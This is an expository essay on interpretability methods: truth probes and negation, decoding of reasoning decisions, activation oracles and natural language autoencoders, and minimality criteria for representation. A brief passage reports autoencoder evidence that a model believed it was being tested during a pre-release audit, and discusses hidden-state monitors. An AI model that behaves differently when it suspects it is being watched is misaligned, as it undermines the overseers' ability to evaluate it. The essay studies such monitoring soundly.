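A pedestrian judging the speed and distance of an oncoming car should leave a bigger margin when the estimate is poor, as in fog. Experiments suggest that people and other animals keep track of how uncertain they are. But if a neural response grows stronger in fog, it might represent uncertainty or only the low contrast of the scene. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, call this ambiguity representational indeterminacy. They argue that existing definitions of a probabilistic representation can't distinguish a representation of uncertainty from one of something related to it.

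They therefore require source invariance, meaning that the response has to encode uncertainty whatever its source. If a brief glimpse on a clear day leaves the pedestrian as unsure as a long look through fog, the response should be the same. This is invariance in Pohl and colleagues' sense, with the source of uncertainty as the other feature.

A decoder trained on fog and glimpses together could learn separate rules for contrast and viewing time and add the results. A stricter test would train the decoder on fog alone and try it on glimpses. Even then, the response might fail for a source nobody has tried, so passing the test rules out some rival interpretations but never all of them.

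Lippl and colleagues also require the response to help the animal learn new tasks that would be harder to learn without probabilities. They add this second requirement because a response could encode uncertainty without encoding a probability distribution, and because almost any behaviour can look like probabilistic reasoning if one is free to choose the assumptions behind it. The second requirement concerns the format of the representation more than its subject, but source invariance is useful for many subjects besides uncertainty. For instance, a state that represents truth should do so whatever the form of the sentence.

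### Truth probes

Language models often write falsehoods confidently, so it would be useful to read from their hidden states whether they represent a statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. Each probe did well on a topic left out of its training data, which suggested that it used a signal that was not specific to its training topics.

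Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, but five of the six probes scored worse than chance. New probes trained on data that included 550 negated statements about companies still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

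Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that correlates with truth in the training data, which could have been "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" or "commonly believed". Researchers can add examples that rule some of these out. The last two are harder to rule out because researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and those are mostly statements that people already believe and can look up.

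They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and are far apart. On LLaMA 30b the probes learned to do this, but they were right only 50% to 57% of the time. A probe that tracks truth would meet both conditions, but so would a probe that tracks any other property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it.

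The scores below chance on negated sentences suggest that the probe found something, since a probe that had found nothing would be right about half the time. Consider statements about which country a city is in, where a statement is a match if the city is in the country it names. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both matches, but only the first is true. Match and truth always agree in sentences without "not", so a probe could learn either. But they are always opposite in sentences with "not", so a probe that learned match will get every one of those wrong. Its sensitivity to truth is 1 on the plain sentences and drops to 0 when an equal number of negated ones are added.

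*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) later found something very similar. Probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on negated statements too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already suggested that this failure depends more on the language model than on the probe.

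*Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes on base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. Probes trained on simple statements gave false negated statements higher scores, on average, than true ones. The average score of true statements minus that of false ones, measured in standard deviations (d′), was −1.28 for the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 for that of Apertus. The study concludes that the general "truth direction" in these models tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of negation.

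Yet other probes could read the truth of every negated statement from the same models. The models' answers made little use of this information. OLMo 2's answers separated true from false negated statements only weakly (0.80), and Apertus's answers ranked them in the wrong order (−0.88). Further training on example answers fixed this, although the probes had already been at their ceiling before that training.

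If a state represents whatever can be read from it, the base models represented both match and truth. Someone who cares about which information the model uses may say that they represented only match, but the evidence for this is incomplete because nobody tested whether the individual answers followed the match direction.

### The next mention or the final answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have used probes to find the point at which a model settles on an answer. But the reasoning usually mentions several candidates, and just before the model writes one, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. If that candidate is also the final answer, a successful probe could be detecting either the decision or the next few words.

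Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used synthetic puzzles to separate the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer. They kept only the runs in which the model eventually got the right answer. From each run they took the hidden state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided that the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer.

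The two probes need different baselines. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in K. The next mention can't be the right answer, so a probe for the next mention that had learned only to rule out the right answer would succeed one time in K − 1.

| Model | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
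| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In the Qwen model, the final answer could be decoded reliably only just before the model wrote it. Decoding accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens (words or word fragments) before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who looked only one token before the answer would seem to have found a decision.

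The low scores for the final answer might have come from a weak probe. To check, Han and colleagues added the right answer's vector to the states at various strengths and retrained the probe. In the Qwen model, adding the vector at one tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal in the format they had added, but the model might encode its answer differently.

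They then found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions after a long stretch of reasoning. Here the probes could use all the hidden states up to the current position. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the probe for the next option the model would mention. The probe could decode the final answer before the model had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions itself.

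The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, and nobody knows which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but the next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzles. For now, a high score for the final answer means little without a score for the next mention at the same position. Even when a probe can read a final answer early, the model's answer could still change.

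An exploratory intervention supports the distinction. In the Qwen3.5 model, Han and colleagues replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The researchers set no limit in advance on how large an effect would count, so the result doesn't prove that the final answer is independent of the swapped state.

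### How much correlation a probe can tolerate

A probe may tolerate some correlation between variables in its training data. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some of them to control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and being about science, occurred together. They trained linear probes on hidden states from two small language models and checked how closely each probe's score followed the true labels.

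The probes performed well until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, and then got worse. Most sparse autoencoders did worse than the probes at correlations up to 0.9. One type of autoencoder kept its performance even at a correlation of 1. It learns from the differences between pairs of hidden states whose inputs differ in some of the properties, so it relies on more than the labels' joint frequencies. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated properties without extra assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions to the correlation are enough in principle.

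This is fairly encouraging, since 0.5 is a substantial correlation. But the sentences were simple, the labels were perfect and the researchers knew which properties to vary. In the plain statements about cities and countries, truth and match have a correlation of 1, and people only noticed because someone thought to add "not". Being able to read two properties separately also doesn't guarantee that you can change them separately. When Mueller and colleagues adjusted the autoencoder feature that best tracked one property, other properties often changed too.

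### The world, the text or people's beliefs

Suppose a probe decodes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from a hidden state. The state correlates with the fact itself, with how people write about Canberra, and with what nearly everyone who knows the subject believes. These three may be impossible to tell apart in most of a model's training data, and philosophers disagree about which of them the state represents.

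*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the hidden states of language models don't represent the world. It starts from the teleosemantic view that a state's content depends on what the state was selected for. Pre-training selects for predicting text, so on this argument the states represent which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, because the example texts and ratings reflect what people think. The paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world directly to understand things about it.

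When text, belief and fact differ, training rewards the model for matching the text or the belief rather than the fact. For example, a model that has to predict ordinary text does better by repeating a popular myth than by correcting it, and a rater who believes the myth will also reward the model for repeating it.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) sets out some replies. One is that people also know many things only through language, so a link to the world that passes through text is not unusual. Another, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that fine-tuning can train a model to align its outputs with how things are, which could give its states the function of tracking the world. They suggest that a prompt with examples might do the same. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, rejects the argument about fine-tuning because he thinks a model trained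 on human ratings only borrows the raters' connection to the world.

Cojocariu's objection is strongest when people rate the model's outputs. Developers also train models on problems that a computer can mark, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. A program that fails gets no reward, however many people believe it works. If training history determines content, there is a better case that the states shaped by such training are about something other than opinion, at least when they concern code.

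The experiments on negation fit part of the ICML paper's account. A direction that tracks whether a city and a country belong together, and ignores "not", is roughly what we would expect from a system that represents which words occur together. The account also fits the finding that further training made the models use the truth of negated sentences. But that truth could already be decoded from the base models, and it depends on the "not" as well as on the association between the city and the country. These sentences also can't separate truth from common belief, because nobody disputes which country Paris is in. To separate the two, researchers need statements that most people get wrong but whose truth or falsity the model could have learned.

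### Decoders that answer in plain language

A growing number of decoders describe a hidden state in ordinary English, so nobody has to choose the variable in advance. With Patchscopes, a researcher inserts the state into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets a language model, often a copy of the one under study, continue the text. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that has been further trained to answer questions about states inserted into its prompt. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the training questions cover hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and the text just before or after the state.

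Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, learn without questions or answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer AV, turns a state h into a short text z. A second copy, the reconstructor AR, tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the average error small:

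error = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the text must have captured a good deal of what distinguishes that state from others.

The trouble with all these methods is that a hidden state usually contains a lot of information about the prompt. A decoder that is itself a language model can recover the prompt and then work out the rest. Ask it what a state contains about the currency of the United States, and it may know the answer without finding it in the state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving the same language model the text of the prompt and no hidden states at all. These are the average scores on six sets of factual questions:

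| Model | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Prompt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The hidden states gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's states and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method answered 82% of questions about currencies correctly, compared with 79% for the trained decoder. So the decoder might only be recovering the prompt, at least on the questions used in earlier studies.

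To find out, they trained the model under study, but not the decoder, on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and confirmed that the model had learned them. Both kinds of decoder then scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the decoder had learned about the invented people, so a faithful description should have contained none of these facts. The decoders still produced them, scoring between 12% and 50%. Chance may account for some of this, especially for Patchscopes, which is marked correct if any of its many outputs contains the answer. Still, the result is strong evidence that a fluent description can come from what the decoder itself has learned.

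Li and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models, mostly on question answering. They did not test natural language autoencoders, which face a version of the same problem because a paraphrase of the prompt may help the reconstructor as much as an account of what the model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the reconstructor produces its vector by reading a description inside a fixed prompt, whereas the original state arose while the model was processing something else. A text can therefore identify a state without explaining what the state does.

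The best evidence for these autoencoders comes from cases where the description goes beyond the prompt. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they produced descriptions suggesting that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their findings with other methods, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation. But "this is a test" may correlate with other variables, such as how artificial the situation looks. Prompts that look artificial but aren't tests, and tests that look natural, would help separate the two.

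Errors are common enough to matter. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that autoencoder descriptions make false claims about the text the model has read, at a rate that doesn't fall with more training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer doesn't indicate how certain it is. In tests it describes, about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and multiple-choice or yes-or-no formats seemed more informative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't safe evidence that the concept is absent.

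Developers are using such tools anyway, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect hidden states directly. A monitor can be useful without identifying a state's content exactly, as long as what it reads stays correlated with the behaviour its developers want to catch. Truth probes met this condition for affirmative statements but not for negated ones.

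## Telling a computed variable from a copied input

A probe can mislead even when its target isn't correlated with any rival variable. At stage 1 of the two-stage addition network, a linear probe reads the sum perfectly from a state that holds only the two digits. Better data can't expose the problem, because the probe is right on every possible input. We need other evidence to tell whether a state holds a variable or only the inputs from which a probe can compute it. The most careful work on this question comes from neuroscientists who study how brains handle uncertainty.

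### A test with a third cue

Someone who both sees and hears a bird in a tree has two cues to its location, and the best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable cue. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on a task of this kind, called cue combination. Each cue was the activity of 50 simulated neurons, which had different preferred locations and noisy spike counts. Each neuron fired most for its preferred location. A multiplier called the gain varied from trial to trial, and a higher gain meant more spikes and so more reliable information. The network had 200 hidden units and one output. Its only training feedback was the true location, which didn't include how uncertain the estimate should have been.

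An ideal observer would compute a posterior, which is the probability distribution over the hidden cause (here, the location) given the input. Let r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ be the spike counts of the two neurons that prefer location φᵢ, and let σ be the width of the neurons' response curves. The posterior is then roughly a bell curve with

mean = Σ φᵢ(r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ) / Σ (r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ)

variance = σ² / Σ (r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ)

Two totals therefore summarise a hundred spike counts. The network's output requires only the mean, but Orhan and Ma wanted to know whether the hidden layer also encoded the variance.

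To find out, they froze the trained hidden layer, connected it to a larger network that received a third cue, and trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three. If the first two cues give a mean of μ₁₂ with variance v₁₂, and the third gives μ₃ with variance v₃, the best estimate is

(μ₁₂/v₁₂ + μ₃/v₃) / (1/v₁₂ + 1/v₃)

Suppose the first two cues together give an estimate of 10 with variance v₁₂, and the third gives 14 with variance 3. The best estimate from all three is 11 if v₁₂ is 1, but 12 if v₁₂ is 3. A hidden layer that kept the estimate of 10 but not its variance couldn't distinguish these cases.

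The larger network did nearly as well as the ideal observer. Orhan and Ma concluded that the hidden layer largely preserved information about the width of the posterior, and that probabilistic inference emerges naturally from ordinary training.

### The copycat network

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a hidden layer could pass this test without computing anything. If it copies its hundred inputs into a hundred of its units and leaves the other hundred at zero, the frozen layer passes on everything about the first two cues, and the rest of the larger network can do all the computation. They call this a copycat network. They use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a group of neurons represents a posterior because a decoder can compute one from its activity. Since the input contains all the available information about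 the posterior, a faithful copy of it will pass any test of decodability with a powerful enough decoder.

Orhan and Ma's results give some evidence that their networks computed the variance and some that the networks only copied the input. The researchers expected information about the variance to survive in most networks, because even a small number of random mixtures of the inputs preserves much of the information in them. But when they left the hidden layer's weights random and trained only the output, the error on cue combination was more than twice the ideal observer's. In the trained networks, fewer hidden units also tended to be active when the input was more reliable. Training had clearly put the input into a more useful format, but the hidden units may still have carried only the input.

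### Sufficiency and minimality

Kalburge and Lengyel therefore add a second requirement. Let X be the input, r the hidden state and z the hidden cause. A state is sufficient if it keeps everything in the input that bears on the posterior, and minimal if it keeps nothing beyond that. The ideal state is

r* = the r with the smallest I(X;r), among those with I(z;X|r) ≤ α

The quantity I(z;X|r) is the information the input would still add about the cause once the state is known. If α is zero, the state must be fully sufficient, and the formula selects the sufficient state that keeps the least information about the input. A copycat network's state is sufficient, but it keeps far more information about the input than sufficiency requires.

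Minimality has the advantage of covering every irrelevant variable at once, whereas tests of source invariance have to cover the sources of uncertainty one by one. A minimal state can't distinguish two inputs that lead to the same posterior, however they differ. It may still carry some information about the gain, because the gain affects the number of spikes, which sets the variance.

Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish strong from weak representations. A strong representation has discarded all information irrelevant to the posterior, so later stages can't recover it. A weak representation may keep such information, as long as some linear projection of the state is sufficient and minimal for the posterior. Later stages can then read only that projection. They accept that a weak representation is sometimes the better design, since unknown future tasks may require information that looks irrelevant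 now.

### Tasks, probes and benchmarks

Instead of estimating mutual information, Kalburge and Lengyel used the losses of trained probes, a step that usable information helps to justify. They call the result the functional information bottleneck. They tested it on three of Orhan and Ma's tasks, chosen because the correct posterior can be calculated exactly:

| Task | Input | What the network estimates | Hidden layer |
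|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Two groups of 50 neurons responding to the same stimulus | The stimulus | 200 units |
| Coordinate transformation | Two groups of 50 neurons, each responding to its own stimulus | The sum of the two stimuli | 200 units |
| Kalman filtering | A sequence of 40 noisy measurements | The current value of a changing quantity | 13 recurrent units |

Coordinate transformation is similar to the addition network's task, but with noise. Animals perform this transformation when they add the direction of their eyes to an object's position on the retina to find where the object is relative to their head.

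A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity by correcting its own predictions:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + ν)

P is the variance of the prediction and ν is the variance of the measurement noise. In this task ν was constant within each sequence but varied from 0.25 to 1.25 across sequences. With the settings Kalburge and Lengyel used, K settles at about 0.71 for the lowest noise and 0.38 for the highest. The network did not receive ν as an input, so it had to infer from the measurements how much weight to give each one.

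Kalburge and Lengyel trained three kinds of probe on the hidden states. A posterior probe with 512 hidden units predicted the whole posterior, divided into 209 to 300 bins. To test for weak representation, they used a linear posterior probe with the same target but no hidden units. They trained an input probe to reconstruct the spike counts or, in the filtering task, the measurement from 0, 1, 2, 4 or 7 steps earlier. If the representation is strong, the posterior probe should succeed and the input probe should do badly.

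How bad the result is depends on what an ideal code would keep, so the researchers built two benchmark networks. One was the copycat, which for filtering stored the last 13 measurements, because a Kalman filter limited to those was almost identical to a full one. Older measurements have little influence in this task, since even at the highest noise, each further step back multiplies a measurement's weight by about 0.47. The other network had a hidden layer built from the correct posterior so that the log posterior was a linear function of the activity.

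### What the probes found

In cue combination and coordinate transformation, the posterior probes did well, as Orhan and Ma would have predicted. But the input probes did about as well on the trained networks as on the copycats. The networks had reformatted their inputs to solve the task but had not compressed them. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), found the same result with initial weights of three different sizes. Some networks compressed their inputs early in training on coordinate transformation but lost the compression as the posterior became easier to decode.

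Compression did appear when the networks trained only on low gains and then had to handle higher ones, especially in cue combination. But these networks discarded information about how the posterior's width varied, which they should have kept. By the end of training, their states were about as informative as a benchmark that knew the posterior's mean and assumed a constant width.

A layer with 200 units can be expected to retain a hundred inputs, since training doesn't reward it for discarding them. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore trained cue-combination networks with as few as 6 hidden units, when by their count 4 numbers are enough to specify the posterior. Accuracy fell considerably, and the networks lost information about uncertainty. This is weak evidence that training fails to find minimal codes, because the architecture was also an obstacle. The best estimate is a ratio of two totals,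 but the output unit can only take a weighted sum of the hidden units. A wide layer can approximate the ratio with many units that each depend only on the two totals, while a layer of 6 can do this only crudely.

The recurrent networks discarded more of the older measurements than of the recent ones, but they didn't come close to the ideal filter. Their posteriors were also considerably harder to decode than those of either benchmark, and both compression and decodability got worse during training. The same pattern held when Kalburge and Lengyel cut the networks to 5 units, too few to store the 13 measurements that the copycat needed. These small networks still tracked the changing quantity well, but they encoded uncertainty no better than the copycat did. The recurrent networks already do poorly on sufficiency, so minimality isn't needed to judge them.

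The evidence for weak representation was mixed. In cue combination, a linear probe could read the posterior from the trained networks, but also from the copycat, because the logarithm of the posterior is already a weighted sum of the spike counts. In coordinate transformation, where the copycat's posterior is harder to read linearly, the trained networks did better than the copycat but worse than the ideal code. However, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller in the trained networks than in untrained ones. In filtering, there was little sign of a linear format.

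### The addition network again

Suppose the target is the sum of the digits. Both stages of the addition network determine the sum, so both are sufficient. Minimality separates them. Any state r that determines the sum must keep at least as much information about the input X as the sum itself contains:

I(X;r) ≥ I(sum;r) = H(sum) = 4.03 bits

The first step is the data-processing inequality, which applies because the sum is computed from the input. Stage 2 keeps 4.03 of the 6.64 input bits and discards the rest, while stage 1 discards nothing. So stage 2 strongly represents the sum and stage 1 doesn't, which is the answer most people would want.

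Minimality also favours the sum over "at least ten" as the content of stage 2, because stage 2 keeps about 3 bits more than the 0.99 bits that "at least ten" needs. This result was hard to reach with tests of use. In a network without noise, however, a state is sufficient and minimal for a variable exactly when each determines the other. The criterion can therefore reject a proposed content, but like the theories based on shared information, it can't distinguish a variable from its one-to-one relabellings.

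A more serious problem appears if stage 2 holds two numbers, a + b and a − b, and the output still reads only the first. The digits are now recoverable:

a = ((a + b) + (a − b)) / 2

b = ((a + b) − (a − b)) / 2

This altered stage discards nothing, so it fails the strong test for the sum just as stage 1 does. Yet the network has added the digits, stored the result as a separate number and used it to answer. Keeping other information as well doesn't seem to stop the network from representing the sum.

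This looks like a job for the weak test, since one number in the altered stage is the sum and nothing more. But the weak test allows any linear projection, and giving both digits a weight of 1 projects stage 1 onto the sum as well:

| State | Input bits kept | Bits beyond the sum | Strong test for the sum | Weak test for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: a and b | 6.64 | 2.61 | Fails | Passes |
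| Stage 2: a + b | 4.03 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Altered stage 2: a + b and a − b | 6.64 | 2.61 | Fails | Passes |

Neither test distinguishes stage 1 from the altered stage 2, and no other test based on what linear probes can read will either. Each state is an invertible linear transformation of the other, so linear probes can read the same variables from both.

Kalburge and Lengyel could point out that they require minimality only of a particular circuit, not of a whole pathway, because early sensory areas preserve their input. If the circuit is the single unit that holds a + b, it passes the strong test, and no single unit at stage 1 does. This gives the intuitive answer, but only because the sum has a unit to itself. If the altered stage held 3a + b and a + 3b instead, a quarter of their total would still be the sum, but neither unit would hold it. Allowing the circuit to be any direction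 in the space of states would fix that, but then stage 1 would pass too.

Perhaps the distinction matters little when the variable is a weighted sum of the inputs. A later layer can read the sum from stage 1 or from the altered stage with the same single operation, and the only difference is whether an earlier layer has already applied the weights. The readout fallacy matters more when the computation is nonlinear, because then a network can compute something that its next layer couldn't compute in one step.

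### Networks that keep the difference

Trained networks really do keep the difference between two numbers while adding them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder on division by 59. The networks place each number at an angle on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call "Pizza", the network then averages the two positions. Write s for the sum a + b and d for the difference a − b. With k as a multiple of 2π/59, the average is

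½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(kd/2) × (cos(ks/2), sin(ks/2))

The sum sets the line on which this point lies, and the difference sets its distance from the centre. The next layer doubles the angle, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also describes, and produces

|cos(kd/2)| × (cos ks, sin ks)

The direction of this vector now gives the answer, but its length still depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

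In this idealised form, the direction and length together determine both numbers, but not which came first. The input has 11.77 bits, and losing the order removes only 0.98 of them. The state therefore retains 10.78 bits, while the sum needs only 5.88, so the state fails the strong test for the sum.

Here, unlike in the altered addition network, the difference between the two inputs affects the output. It changes the length of the vector, and a shorter vector gives the right answer a smaller lead over the wrong ones. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it was right only 32.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences. With three circles, which have different weak spots, accuracy rose to 91.4%. Because the difference explains the network's errors rather than its successes, a theory like Shea's wouldn't count it as content.

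Zhong and colleagues thought that networks with ordinary attention used another algorithm, "Clock", in which the difference does not affect the correct answer's score. They measured how much that score varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for their main Pizza network, where the difference accounted for most of the variation, and 0.85 for their main Clock network. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of neurons in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly the same arrangement in both. Each group had the disc shape that averaging produces, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, and its activity fell as the two numbers moved apart. Only a network that received the two numbers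 side by side, instead of added together, kept them in separate dimensions.

The weak test does better on this task than on ordinary addition. Knowing only a or only b leaves all 59 remainders equally likely. A linear probe on the two positions, or on their average, can only add a score based on a to a score based on b. The best such probe ignores both, because its training loss is lowest when all its weights are zero. After the angle has doubled, a linear probe can pick the right remainder for all 3,481 pairs. Linear probes therefore detect this computation, but the weak definition, read strictly, still fails because no linear projection of the vector removes the effect of its length.

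### Networks that discard almost nothing

Requiring a network to discard information looks much too strict for transformers. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so earlier information can remain in later layers unless something cancels it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that, under mild assumptions, two different prompts almost never lead to the same final state.

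The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth operations in a standard transformer, this function is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, which random weights have zero probability of landing in. It is easy to construct weights that give the two prompts different final states, which rules out the first case. The result survives training because gradient descent can't move a set of starting weights that has volume into one that has none. Someone could engineer exceptions, such as by giving two words identical vectors. A check of 100,000 real prompts, or about five billion pairs, found no two with the same final state in any of the models tested.

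If minimality means discarding bits, no final state in such a model strongly represents anything less detailed than the whole prompt. A model could classify the sentiment of every review perfectly and still fail the test for sentiment. This doesn't seem like a defect in the model, because it has to predict many kinds of continuation and has no way to determine in advance which details of the prompt will matter.

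Image classifiers offer a cleaner comparison because researchers can build one that keeps all the information about a picture until the final classification step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) did this in *i-RevNet* by designing layers that can all be run backwards. The network matched a standard ResNet's error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, but had about seven times as many parameters. A version closer in size to the ResNet had an error rate of 26.7%. In deeper layers, pictures of the same class were closer together, and a linear probe could separate the classes more easily. By the strong test, the network still doesn't represent a picture's class before the last step, even where a probe separates the classes well.

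A more lenient version of minimality would depend on how hard the extra information is to recover. Recovering it from language models is possible but takes work. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, a small early language model. Their method adjusts a candidate vector until the model turns it into the observed state, then looks for the nearest real token. A wide search recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly but took 27.5 seconds per token. The algorithm from the injectivity paper took 0.65 seconds and recovered every prompt in the same comparison. Both methods run the language model many times and use its states at every position, which no ordinary probe or single later layer could do.

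Information that only such a search can recover is arguably lost to the rest of the network. Kalburge and Lengyel similarly suggest that if only very large probes can reconstruct the input, simpler circuits may be effectively unable to detect it. They used powerful probes in their experiments so that the result would depend less on the probe's design. With a weaker input probe, more networks would count as minimal. Whether a state counts as a copy of its input therefore depends on the probe, as decodability does.

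Lippl and colleagues propose a comparison that avoids an absolute threshold. On one version of their view, a population of neurons represents uncertainty if uncertainty is easier to decode from it than the sources of uncertainty are. They allow that the same neurons could plausibly represent both uncertainty and its sources. This standard gives the expected result for the retina, where object categories are not easy to decode. It also suits i-RevNet's later layers, where the class is easy to decode and the details of the picture are not. It doesn't help with the altered addition network, where the sum, the difference and both digits are equally easy to decode.

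Kalburge and Lengyel say that their framework works best where researchers know how the hidden cause produces the input, because they need that knowledge to calculate the correct posterior and the least information that a sufficient state must keep. They kept their tasks simple for this reason. They expect recordings from real brains to be harder to analyze, because researchers rarely know for certain what the inputs, the relevant neurons or the posterior are. The same difficulty arises for most variables people probe in language models. For example, nobody can write down the correct posterior for whether a sentence is sarcastic, so nobody can calculate how many bits of the sentence a minimal code for sarcasm would keep.

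## Following a variable as layers and steps transform it

We know the two-stage addition network replaces two digits with their sum because it was designed to, but researchers have to discover the steps a trained network uses. A common method is to list the intermediate values that each plausible procedure would produce, then use probes to check which of these values the hidden states track from one layer or time step to the next.

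### Two ways to work through brackets

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks on arithmetic with brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). These networks read one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state, which here had 15 numbers. A network could solve the task recursively, by working out each bracket on its own and storing unfinished results until it needs them. Or it could keep a cumulative total for the whole expression, while tracking whether to add or subtract the next number. Both procedures end at −1, but they pass through different values:

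| Symbol just read | Recursive value | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Final bracket | −1 | −1 |

For each procedure, Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict its value at every step. They tested the probes on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each. In their best recurrent network, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. On expressions of that length, another probe predicted with 93% accuracy whether the network should be adding or subtracting.

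The cumulative and recursive procedures give the same values at the beginning and end of an expression, so a state that follows one will partly predict the other. Comparing their scores is therefore more informative than either score alone. If nobody had tested the cumulative procedure, the recursive procedure's correlation of 0.52 might have looked like modest support for it. The comparison is still limited to procedures someone has thought of, and even the cumulative procedure, which fit better, didn't fit perfectly. The decoded total changed smoothly where the procedure's total jumps. The fit was also poor when the brackets nested to the right, as in 5 − (2 − (3 + 7)), which should be easier for a cumulative procedure because it never has to return to an earlier sign.

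On the cumulative account, the state represents a different calculation after each number, but it always represents "the total so far". A description that refers to the current step can therefore make changing content look constant.

Large language models seem to keep running totals too. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, gave Qwen-72B long additions and probed its states at each plus sign for the total so far. With ten possible totals, the best accuracy in the later layers was 100% at the second plus sign, 62% at the fifth and 37% at the equals sign. The total became readable in about the first ten layers, almost disappeared, then became readable again. A prompt telling the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple" had no effect on the early total but weakened the later one, which suggests that only the later one depends on the task.

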